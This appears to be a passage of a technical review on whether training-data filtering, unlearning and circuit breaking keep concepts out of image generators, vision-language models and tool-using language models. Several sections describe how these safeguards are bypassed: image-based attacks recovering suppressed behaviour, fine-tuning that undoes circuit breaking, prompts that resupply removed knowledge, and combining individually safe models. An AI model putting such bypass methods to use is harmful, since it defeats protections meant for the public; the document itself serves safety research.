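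Researchers could help answer this without retraining the generator, by replacing Safe-CLIP with the original CLIP and running the same prompts. A denoiser trained with Safe-CLIP should be able to work with CLIP, because Safe-CLIP's training keeps the vectors of safe captions close to CLIP's originals. If the rate of unsafe output rose from 9.6% back towards 14.7%, the denoiser must already have been able to generate the additional unsafe pictures, and Safe-CLIP had only kept the requests for them from reaching it.

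The swap would be a problem for developers who release their weights, since users could make it too. For a company that keeps its weights private, Safe-CLIP is useful whatever the explanation. Together with filtering, it lowered unsafe output from 20.6% to 9.6%. The company would have to choose it before training, though. Friedrich and colleagues warn that developers can't easily replace a frozen encoder once large-scale training has begun.

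### Safe fine-tuning raises the floor

Developers usually fine-tune a generator on attractive pictures before releasing it. The researchers did this with Alchemist, a set of about 3,100 such pictures, all of which passed the four classifiers. Unsafe output rose for all seven generators. It went from 16.6% to 25.3% for the filtered generator and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the one trained on unmodified data. Fine-tuning therefore raised the filtered generator's unsafe output by 8.7 points, more than twice the 4 points by which filtering had lowered it.

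The text encoder stayed frozen throughout fine-tuning, so the increase in unsafe output must come from changes in the denoiser. The increase was about 9 percentage points with either encoder. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, the unsafe rate rose from 9.2% to 18.6% with Safe-CLIP and from 15.8% to 24.5% with T5Gemma, so Safe-CLIP kept most of its advantage.

Overtraining is not needed to explain the extra unsafe pictures. The original fine-tuning went through the small picture set about 1,600 times, a schedule that ruined the Safe-CLIP generator's output. The comparison between encoders used a twentieth as many steps, and unsafe output still rose by about nine points with both. However, even this shorter schedule showed each picture about 80 times.

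The researchers think that fine-tuning raises the unsafe rate, even though the pictures used for fine-tuning are safe, because it makes the generator more capable and its output more realistic. They see a similar pattern among 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, whose unsafe output rose by about six points a year. Those generators also differ in their data, safeguards and much else, so capability is only one possible reason for the rise.

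If this is right, the filtered denoiser already had most of what it needed to draw the unsafe pictures, and fine-tuning only made it better at drawing them. The result does not show where the denoiser got that ability. It may have learned to follow T5Gemma's vectors more closely, in which case the encoder's knowledge would have more effect even though the encoder had not changed.

### Composition as the remaining explanation

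After these controls, Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the encoder affects the floor but is not its main source. They now point to the denoiser's ability to compose unsafe content from safe training images. One table in the later version still labels the 16.6% floor "Text encoder baseline", presumably left over from the first version.

Composition explains the differences between categories fairly well. At zero contamination, violence was the largest category, at 5.0% of all pictures, and filtering had barely reduced it. A picture of violence can often be made of things that are harmless on their own, such as an angry man, a kitchen knife and a red stain. Nudity has a more specific look, and filtering reduced it more. This also fits the Meta and Oxford experiments, where networks could draw some arrangements of objects that were missing from their training data, but not missing colors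 or shapes. However, nudity did not disappear. Prompts from the nudity category produced more of the filtered generator's flagged pictures than prompts from any other category. For composition to explain these, the generator would have to have built them from swimwear, bare shoulders or similar images.

In the new argument, as in the old one, the researchers rule out several causes and attribute the remaining unsafe output to one they have not tested directly. Composition is a better candidate than the encoder was, because controlled studies show that small diffusion models can combine properties that appeared only separately in their training data. To test this, researchers could remove one harmless ingredient, such as knives, from an already filtered training set. If pictures of stabbings became rarer while other unsafe pictures did not, the generator must have been using knives to compose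 the stabbings.

The researchers also never replaced the vision models used for the perceptual losses and REPA, so they did not test whether those models indirectly helped composition.

The encoder's role also needs a more direct test. Researchers would have to train two text encoders of the same design, one on ordinary web data and one on data without unsafe material, then use each encoder to train several denoisers on the same filtered images. Unlike the swap to Safe-CLIP, this would compare an encoder that had learned unsafe concepts with one that had not.

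## Vision encoders attached to a filtered language model

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Like an image generator, it usually combines separately trained networks, but it goes from pictures to text. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called the connector converts them into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, describe this design with three functions, here in simpler notation:

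$$e = V(x), \qquad h = P(e), \qquad y = L(q, h).$$

$V$ is the vision encoder, $P$ the connector and $L$ the language model. The picture is $x$, the question's vectors are $q$, and the answer is $y$.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in many experiments, uses a connector to join CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters. LLaVA's developers froze the encoder and trained the connector and language model on pictures paired with text. To compare encoders, researchers sometimes freeze the language model too and train only the connector, as in *LeVLJEPA* (2026).

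A developer could remove every mention of zebras from a language model's training text, then attach a vision encoder that can tell zebras from horses. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose developers filtered out documents about biological threats before training, but nobody appears to have published a test of such a model with a vision encoder attached. Existing experiments leave a concept out of the connector's training data, show the model things that have no name, or try to remove knowledge from a finished model.

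### What the connector can carry

The simplest connector multiplies the encoder's vector for each image patch $j$ by the same matrix, $h_j = W e_j$. Training on captioned images sets the weights in $W$. The resulting vectors don't have to match the vector of any word, so the connector can convey the appearance of something the language model has no word for. It can't restore details that the encoder has discarded.

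A linear connector also has to keep the relations between the encoder's vectors. Let $v_i$ be the encoder's vector for concept $i$, and $w_i$ the vector that the language model would recognize as that concept. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, prove that a matrix with $W v_i = w_i$ for every concept exists if and only if, for all numbers $a_i$,

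$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0.$$

For example, if the encoder places "zebra" at the sum of "horse" and "stripes", the connector must send a zebra to $w_{\text{horse}} + w_{\text{stripes}}$. An ordinary language model may or may not have its own concept of a zebra there. A filtered one has no concept of a zebra, but it still receives a mixture of two concepts it does have.

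Real encoders and language models don't satisfy this condition. Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts from analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". The right answer was among the top ten answers more than 75% of the time for text models, but less than 45% of the time for vision models. A linear connector therefore can't match every concept exactly, though an approximate match may be good enough.

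### One linear map between two frozen models

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tested how much an approximate match can convey. They froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, then trained a single linear layer between them on captioned images from CC3M. They repeated this with encoders trained with different amounts of language supervision.

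| Image encoder | What it learned from | Caption score | Questions answered correctly | Animals named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |
| NF-ResNet50 | Pictures with category labels | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| BEIT | Pictures alone | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet50 with random weights | Nothing | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |

The caption score (CIDEr-D) rewards informative words that also appear in human-written captions. Merullo and colleagues also trained the CLIP encoder and added trainable layers to the language model, but this did not improve the caption score, which was 47.5. The question-answering results are less impressive because GPT-J got 37.0% right without any picture.

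The animal test used pictures of 50 species, each with a list of attributes such as claws, stripes or a jungle habitat. With BEIT, the system usually gave the wrong name, but its most common wrong answer shared about 62% of the right animal's attributes. The figures were 59% for CLIP and 68% for NF-ResNet50. All three trained encoders passed broad visual properties to the language model, but exact names came mainly from those trained with captions or labels. Further training on labeled pictures raised BEIT's caption score from 22.3 to 51.0.

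GPT-J could presumably name all these animals, so it was the encoder that failed to distinguish them. Filtering the language model reverses this, because the encoder can distinguish zebras but the language model has no word for them. Judging by BEIT's mistakes, the system would probably call a zebra a horse or describe a striped animal.

### A concept missing from the captioned pictures

Gideoni and colleagues tested a case in which both large networks had learned the concept but the data used to join them excluded it. They removed a few everyday concepts, including pizza, umbrellas and toothbrushes, from the pictures and text used to train vision-language models, then showed each model about 100 pictures of each missing concept.

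A small model with a frozen image classifier and a frozen GPT-2 named the missing concepts 1.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the same design trained on the full data. For a version of LLaVA-1.5, the rate was 21.5%, compared with 87.3% with the full data. So knowledge in two components does not guarantee that the whole system can use it. Similarly, the networks in the Meta and Oxford experiments recognized colors that they could not draw.

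The models' descriptions were sometimes revealing, though. The LLaVA model described a pizza as "a large, round pie with a crust". Its language model was trained on text about pizza, so a user could probably get the name by asking which dish fits that description. If the developer had filtered the language model instead, asking this should not produce the name.

There are two reasons not to rely on this kind of filtering. First, a connector might carry a missing concept to the language model more easily from CLIP, LLaVA's usual encoder, because CLIP's vectors reflect captions. Gideoni and colleagues deliberately replaced CLIP with an encoder trained only on pictures and category labels. Second, CLIP can name things without a language model, by comparing a picture with a list of candidate names. In the same study, it picked the right name for the test concepts 79.2% of the time from a list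 of 1,000. Anyone who can download CLIP's image and text encoders can do this.

### Things the language model has no word for

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models a marked shape in one picture and asked which of four shapes in a second picture matched it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some shapes were familiar, such as stars and circles, and others were random squiggles that have no name.

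Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model, matched 99.7% of the familiar shapes but only 57.1% of the squiggles. Yet its language model contained the information needed to match the squiggles. When the researchers directly compared the model's internal vectors for the squiggles, the closest pair was correct 86.1% of the time. Asking the model to reason in words lowered its score on squiggles to 37.7%, apparently because it invented misleading descriptions.

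The researchers then taught a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, a name for each squiggle. Its accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with the names of ordinary objects, such as "cup", and to 62.8% with random strings of characters. Training without names, on 1,000 examples of the matching task itself, raised accuracy to about 99%, and the skill carried over to mazes, which the model had not trained on.

A language model that has never read about zebras would be in a similar position when it receives the vectors for an image of a zebra. It could have enough visual information to tell zebras from horses and still fail to say what they are. Someone with the weights could probably teach it the word with modest fine-tuning, as Shahgir and colleagues did with squiggles, but this wouldn't teach it any facts about zebras, such as where they live.

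Image generators and vision-language models therefore fail differently, although in both an unfiltered encoder feeds a filtered network that determines the output. A filtered denoiser has to draw what a name refers to, and it can often do this by combining familiar parts. A filtered language model has to produce the name itself, and most names are arbitrary. Nothing about a striped horse suggests the word "zebra", so filtering should block the name more reliably than it blocks a drawing. The language model can more easily put together a description, which may be all that a user needs. Blocking the name mostly stops a system from identifying a private person, but it may not stop the system from explaining how a device works, because a good description of the visible parts could already reveal too much.

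### Recognizing something and recalling facts about it

To answer a question such as "In which country is this glacier?" about a picture, a system must recognize the glacier and then recall where it is. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested the second step by counting only pictures that a model had identified correctly. They asked 14 vision-language models factual questions about these pictures, then compared the answers with answers to the same questions in text. Where a separate language model existed, they gave it the text questions.

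Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for its original language model. The gap was smaller for models trained extensively on pictures and text together, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better than its language model (53% against 49%).

Venhoff and colleagues traced the problem to when the LLaVA models form a recognizable representation of the pictured thing. A language model normally looks up facts about a named thing in its early layers, but this representation formed only in the middle or late layers, too late for that lookup. Copying early-layer outputs from the text-only model into the LLaVA models closed 35% of the gap, compared with 16% when the researchers copied them to random positions. This is good evidence that the language model holds the facts and the encoder indicates which ones to look up.

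Recognition can be the weaker step in newer models. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering make most of their errors by mistaking one thing for another. When the researchers supplied the right name, the models answered most of those questions correctly.

On this evidence, a language model that never learned the glacier's location should be unable to state it, however well the encoder recognizes the glacier, unless the prompt or a search tool supplies the location. But a model can infer some facts from the image itself. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) gives the example of guessing that a person speaks French because they are wearing a French national team uniform. Filtering biographies out of the language model's training data would not prevent that guess.

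### Removing a concept from the language model alone

Concept erasure in language models usually goes by the name of unlearning. If unlearning with text also worked for pictures, a developer could treat the language model and leave the encoder alone. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on two LLaVA models, using harmful requests. They froze the encoder and connector and trained the language model to minimize

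$$-0.5\,\ell(\text{harmful answer}) + \ell(\text{refusal}) + \text{KL}(\text{original} \,\Vert\, \text{current}).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual training loss, which is high when the model gives an answer low probability. The first term therefore makes harmful answers less likely, and the second makes refusals more likely. The third measures how much the model's responses to harmless questions have changed.

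Training on text alone also made the models much less likely to give harmful answers to attacks that combine pictures with text. LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one collection of these attacks and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another. Unlearning with pictures took more than six times as long and left higher rates, 28.5% and 21.0%. But those pictures came from one small attack collection, and the researchers acknowledge that its narrow coverage may explain the difference.

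These results measure what the models were willing to say rather than what they knew. In one example, the treated model refused to help but correctly identified the drug pipes in the picture. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, also found that the protection was shallow. Text-only unlearning lowered the success rate of picture-based attacks to below 5% in three models with different kinds of connector, but presenting requests in a wider variety of images recovered up to 58–69% of the suppressed behavior. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers' two automatic judges often disagreed.

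#### Facts about real people and places

The strongest evidence against relying on text comes from an experiment on forgetting specific facts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, chose 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models recognized by both name and picture. They trained the models to forget facts about these subjects, using either text alone or text with pictures, then asked the same questions in both forms. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B with the method that removed the most.

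| Training used to forget | Correct answers when the question gives a name | Correct answers when it shows a picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text alone | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Text with pictures | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Text-only training lowered accuracy by 35 points for named subjects but by only 12 points for pictured ones. Even those 12 points may not be targeted forgetting, because accuracy on pictures of subjects the model was supposed to remember also fell by 12 points, from 80.8% to 68.9%. After this training, the model answered that it didn't know exactly where Taylor Swift was born when the question named her, but gave the right town when the question showed her picture instead. The gap between named and pictured subjects also appeared in the 32-billion-parameter version and with all four unlearning methods.

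Refusing harmful requests and forgetting facts are different tasks, which probably explains much of the disagreement with Chakraborty and colleagues. A model can learn a general habit of refusing and apply it to many kinds of input, but training it not to answer questions containing a particular name may change little besides its response to that name. Venhoff and colleagues' work suggests another reason, which is that pictures and names can lead to the same fact through different layers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Venhoff and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL used similar layers for both, and Liu and colleagues saw the gap in its successor.

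Training with pictures does not fully solve the problem either. In *PULSE* (2025), unlearning with pictures reduced accuracy on picture questions from 78.0% to 9.6%, but accuracy on the matching text questions fell only from 76.8% to 35.2%. The researchers suspect that such training may merely break the link between the image and the knowledge. *Words Before Pixels* (2026) reports that the most effective training sets for unlearning were mostly text but usually included some examples that combined text with pictures.

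#### What unlearning can tell us about filtering

When a model still reveals a fact in response to pictures after text-only unlearning, the vision encoder is an unlikely source of that fact. Taylor Swift's face, for example, does not show where she was born. More likely, the fact was still in the language model and the picture provided another way to retrieve it. Filtering the text before training should prevent retrieval through either text or pictures, because the language model would not have stored the fact. The poor results of text-only unlearning are therefore a weak argument against filtering a language model's text.

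A vision-language model learns from more than its original text. Venhoff and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-VL was trained on over 4 trillion tokens of mixed data, including pictures. If a developer filters the language model's text but then trains it on unfiltered captions and questions about pictures, the model can learn the concept's name and facts about it from them. The filter has to cover this later data too, including any captions that another model wrote.

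## Language models that lack a concept but can look it up

Filtering training text limits what a language model learns before release, but the model can still receive information through its context, which is all the text it processes when it writes an answer. Many products fill part of the context automatically. For example, a retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A model may also be able to call tools, which are programs such as search engines or other AI models.

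A model trained without any mention of zebras has learned no facts about them, but if it can search an encyclopedia, it can find the article and answer from that. The encyclopedia is then a component that contains information about zebras and that the developer never filtered. Whether the filter still achieves anything depends on how well the model can use information about a topic that appears only in its context.

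### Filtering a subject out of the training text

For *Deep Ignorance*, a team led by Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The main comparison models differed only in how the team had filtered their data. The team tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats.

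The filter used a blocklist of technical terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on the subject. After pruning, the list had 6,178 terms. A program searched more than 400 million documents and flagged any that contained at least two of the terms. In a check on labeled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training set. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

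The "strong" filter discarded every suspect document, 8–9% of the total, without using the classifier. The "weak" filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens.

Always choosing the longest of the four answers on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scores each answer separately, so it can't compare them. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

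| Training text | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Filtering lowered scores to about the level of guessing when the models considered each answer separately, with little loss of general knowledge. In the multiple-choice version, the filtered models kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of this remaining advantage may come from skill at eliminating wrong options rather than knowledge of biology.

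The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. They tested a model that another team had trained after filtering out toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and prompts containing examples of harmful answers worked on it more often.

### Putting the subject back by fine-tuning

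The team then fine-tuned its models on 24,453 papers from the same collection as the test questions, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training to scramble a model's internal activity on chosen topics. Fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the models were trained only on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the same text had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

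This is much better protection than filtering gave the image generators in Creţu and colleagues' tests. That is probably because a denoiser can infer much of a child's appearance from what it has learned about adults, whereas a language model can seldom infer a specific scientific fact from related ones.

The attack took only 17 hours on two processors, so computing power would not be an obstacle. The researchers expect good training data to be the bottleneck, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum paid for test questions as well as selecting papers, and the papers came from a public archive.

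### Later filtering results

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). This reduced the model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third and preserved its useful abilities. OpenAI also filtered the training data of its open-weight model GPT-OSS, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card that Fortune (2025) quotes. Microsoft's image generator Lens uses GPT-OSS as its text encoder, so one of its components was trained on filtered data, although the filter targeted a subject with little bearing on images.

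Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, partly because GPT-2 had learned basic French from fragments in English documents. They chose medicine as a harmless subject to remove and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, which is encouraging, but even the largest model was small.

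The filtered models could still recognize medical text. A linear probe separated medical tokens from others almost as well as in an unfiltered model, and the researchers could train the models to refuse medical questions. The researchers think the models mostly separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, because probes had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered language model can therefore recognize a subject slightly without having learned any of its content.

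In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much text it takes to restore a removed subject. They trained small models (254 million parameters) on Wikipedia without its biology articles, then fine-tuned them until they predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did. This took 85 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million for a model that had learned the subject before a standard unlearning method suppressed it. The original collection contained only about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so the filtered model apparently had to learn much of the subject from scratch. Also removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science raised the requirement only to 92 million.

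Developers can train a model against a subject as well as filtering it out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

### The argument that removal can't control output

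These results all concern what a model's weights contain. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that focusing on the weights is the wrong way to control what a model produces. They write about unlearning, but their argument covers even perfect unlearning, which leaves a model exactly as if it had never trained on the unwanted data. A perfect filter would produce the same model, so the argument applies to filtering too.

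"UnUnlearning" distinguishes basic facts (axioms) from concepts that build on them (theorems). In its example, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If a developer removes "tiger" completely, the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals. A user can then write in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the basic facts too, and the model would no longer understand zebras.

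Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat M$ the model after removal and $\hat X$ the removed material. The claim is that for a suitable prompt,

$$\hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X) \approx M(\hat X).$$

This is another case of composition, in which the user's definition plays the same role as the text encoder's vector in an image generator. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters on prompts and answers, but expect those filters to be imperfect. Developers can also teach the model to refuse, but a malicious user can learn from a refusal which requests are worth pursuing.

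Shumailov and colleagues argue that a capable model could use what a prompt supplies, but they ran no experiments, which would be needed to measure how well it does so.

### The open-book test

*Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the filtered subject. In the closed-book version, the models received only the question. In the open-book version, they also received the abstract, as if a search tool had found exactly the right document.

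The filter had kept the facts out of the weights, and without the abstracts the filtered model did little better than guessing. Adding a single-paragraph abstract to the prompt brought its score close to the unfiltered model's, though *Deep Ignorance* notes that it remained slightly lower.

Circuit breaking worked better here, because it disrupts the model's processing of the topic wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. Combining filtering with circuit breaking is therefore more useful to a company that keeps its weights private than to one that releases them.

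### Whether missing background still matters

One reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that facts are little use without the background to understand them. Someone with no training in chemistry can find a temperature in a chemistry paper but can't tell whether it is a misprint or work out what to do when a step fails. A filtered model with a search tool might have the same difficulty. Shumailov and colleagues partly concede this, since their argument assumes the model still has the basic facts.

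Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models lacked much of the medical background. When a question contained a medical term, they repeated it but almost always misused it. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". But these models were small and received only a question, so the result doesn't show what they could have done with a good medical article.

The open-book test is more direct. Even with the abstract, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. At first this seems to count against the reply, because the gap should have been much larger if missing background mattered much. The researchers suggest that the best performance may need knowledge in the weights as well as in the context.

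However, the filtered models may not have lacked much background. The researchers trained their classifier to keep general biology papers, and the models' general knowledge scores barely changed. The models had lost mostly specialist detail, which the abstract then supplied. Shumailov and colleagues describe this situation, in which the theorem is gone but the axioms remain.

It is also unclear how much background the questions required. The researchers describe them as trivial for a nonexpert who has the abstract, yet they instructed Claude to write challenging PhD-level questions that would require "solid background knowledge" even with the paper at hand. The filtered model's high score is good evidence against the reply if Claude wrote such questions, but weak evidence if anyone could answer most of them by finding the right sentence. Either way, each answer was in the text, and no question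 required a model to combine several papers, notice an error or plan a series of steps.

So the data refute a strong version of the reply, that a filtered model can't use specialist information at all. A weaker version, that missing background limits longer and harder work, is untested and may become less true as models improve. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a filtered skill from a few examples supplied by a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists a related open question, whether models can piece together unsafe capabilities from entirely harmless training data.

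A harmless subject would allow a better test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, so it should know nothing about computer programming. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), its developers gave it a few example programs in its context and then set it Python problems. Researchers could vary how much the examples explain and how far each problem goes beyond them, then compare the results with those of a similar model trained on modern text.

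*Deep Ignorance* also defends filtering on the grounds that if a search can turn up the dangerous information, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable for a question that one abstract can answer, but less convincing when the model can read a hundred documents and combine them, which a search engine doesn't do for its user.

### Controlling a tool and controlling an encoder

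A language model can also call a second model that has learned what the first one lacks. Some of these specialist models have filtered training data too. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, which models genomes, and ESM3-open, which models proteins, left out certain viral data. Other researchers found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded data improved some of its dual-use abilities, meaning those with both beneficial and harmful uses. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that people can produce harmful output far more often by combining individually safe models than by using any one of them, so checking each model separately is not enough.

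A company that runs the whole system has more control over a search tool than over a frozen encoder. The tool takes a written query and returns written documents, and the company can log or block either. An encoder passes on vectors, which are much harder to inspect. Filtering may also help with monitoring. Rathi and Radford point out that a model that hasn't learned a subject in training has to work through it at length in its written reasoning, which gives a classifier more text to check.

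The company can also decide who may use a tool. *Deep Ignorance* suggests connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users, such as researchers with a legitimate need, and giving everyone else the same model without the database. If a problem appears after release, the company can disconnect the database that day, leaving the model with only the knowledge in its weights.

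An image generator can't work without its text encoder, because it has no other way to read the prompt. A developer can replace the encoder only with one whose vectors the denoiser can use. A language model's vision encoder is easier to disconnect, but the model then can't process any images, including those unrelated to the filtered concept.

Some researchers are trying to make knowledge inside a model as easy to remove as a tool. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including one of its 32 attention heads. Text labeled as biology could change only that part, which they set to zero after training. One training run gives two models, one with the biology knowledge and one without it. The model without it was about as hard to retrain in biology as a model trained on strictly filtered text, and the method worked better than filtering when some labels were wrong.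 It required about 5% more computation. Anthropic describes a method with a similar aim, called GRAM, but cautions that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate.

Even if a company controls a model's tools, users can paste a document into the prompt, which has the same effect as a search, so the company has to check prompts too. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can connect the model to their own search engine, without logs or restrictions.

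## What a system-level guarantee would require

A developer who calls a system free of some concept may mean that the concept was excluded from what went into the system, that the system cannot produce it, or that it is hard to make the system produce it. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another, but most of those inferences fail.

### Exclusion, incapacity and difficulty

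Exclusion concerns a system's history. Let $\text{Anc}(S)$ be all the datasets behind a system $S$, including those behind any model that supplied vectors, captions, pictures or training signals along the way. If $D_{\{c\}}$ is the set of examples in a dataset $D$ that show or describe the concept $c$, exclusion means

$$D_{\{c\}} = \varnothing \quad\text{for every } D \in \text{Anc}(S).$$

Incapacity concerns outputs. Whatever the prompt $p$, the chance over the starting noise $z$ that the system produces the concept is zero:

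$$\Pr_z\left[L_c(S(p,z)) = \text{True}\right] = 0 \quad\text{for every } p.$$

A more modest guarantee is one of difficulty, meaning that a specified kind of attacker would need at least a specified amount of effort to succeed. That effort can be measured in queries, as in the security game of Creţu and colleagues.

Filtering the denoiser's images empties $D_{\{c\}}$ for that dataset but leaves the other components' datasets unchanged. Even excluding the concept from every dataset would not guarantee that the system can't generate it, or that generating it would be difficult. Sethi and colleagues' small diffusion models had no pretrained parts, yet they generated many combinations missing from their training data, often at the first attempt.

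Incapacity does not require exclusion either, since the toy generator could not draw a saxophone even though its encoder had a distinct vector for the word. A company can also make a concept hard to obtain from a completely unfiltered model by keeping the weights private and checking every output, so difficulty requires neither exclusion nor incapacity. The only valid inference is from incapacity to difficulty, and it holds only for the attackers that the incapacity claim covers. For example, a generator that cannot draw something from any prompt may draw it after an hour of fine-tuning.

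A useful guarantee has to state how likely the system is to produce the concept, or how much effort it would take to make it do so, because no choice of training data can make most generators strictly incapable of producing it. A language model's softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible text has some chance of appearing unless the settings cut off unlikely tokens. A flow-matching image generator turns noise into an image by following a path $dx/dt = v(x,t,p)$. If $v$ is smooth enough, anyone with the weights can follow the path backwards from any picture, so even a picture of a zebra has some starting noise that leads to it. (Real systems take a few dozen steps along the path, which makes this only approximately true.) But finding the noise this way requires already having the picture, so it doesn't help an attacker.

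Tests can provide only limited support for a system-level guarantee. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate $r$ is about $3/n$, from solving $(1-r)^n = 0.05$. Creţu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for Sprigatito 105 times without success, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.8% for prompts of that kind. At that rate, an attacker would need about 105 queries for a 95% chance of at least one success. A run of failures supports a claim about roughly as many queries as the testers made, and is weak evidence about an attacker who writes different prompts.

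The same arithmetic applies to PRX-1.2B, the generator in *No Safe Dose*. Suppose an attacker draws prompts at random from the study's test set and wants a 95% chance of getting at least one flagged picture. At the rates Friedrich and colleagues measured, the attacker needs 13 queries with the unmodified training data, 17 with the filtered data, and 30 with the filtered data and Safe-CLIP. Halving the rate of unsafe output is worthwhile for a service with millions of users, but it delays a determined attacker by perhaps a minute or two.

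### The ancestry of PRX-1.2B

It seems a developer could at least check exclusion by listing every ancestor of the system. PRX-1.2B is a good system to try this on because its documentation is unusually open. The list below gives the ancestors of the version with "0%" unsafe training images.

| Ancestor | What it contributed | Status of its own training data |
|---|---|---|
| T5Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Text vectors, in training and generation | Web text, not filtered for this study |
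| Autoencoder | Nothing, because the denoiser works on pixels | None |
| LPIPS and DINOv2 | Perceptual losses | Images, not filtered for this study |
| REPA's teacher, probably DINOv3 | Target vectors for each image patch | Images, not filtered for this study |
| FLUX models | About 7.7 million pictures before filtering | Not disclosed |
| Midjourney v6 | About 1 million pictures before filtering | Not disclosed |
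| Gemini 1.5 | Captions for the Midjourney pictures | Not disclosed |
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion parameters | The decision to keep or discard each picture | Includes unsafe images, which it had to learn to recognize |

Only the denoiser's own dataset went through the filter. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the concept was excluded from the training data of FLUX, Midjourney and Gemini, and it certainly wasn't excluded from LlavaGuard's.

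The list also includes the components of the models that generated the training data. FLUX.1 uses CLIP and T5 as text encoders, so CLIP helped make the pictures that trained PRX-1.2B, even though this version of PRX doesn't contain CLIP. The list also includes whoever or whatever wrote the prompts for those pictures and the "reasoning-augmented" captions that came with six million of them.

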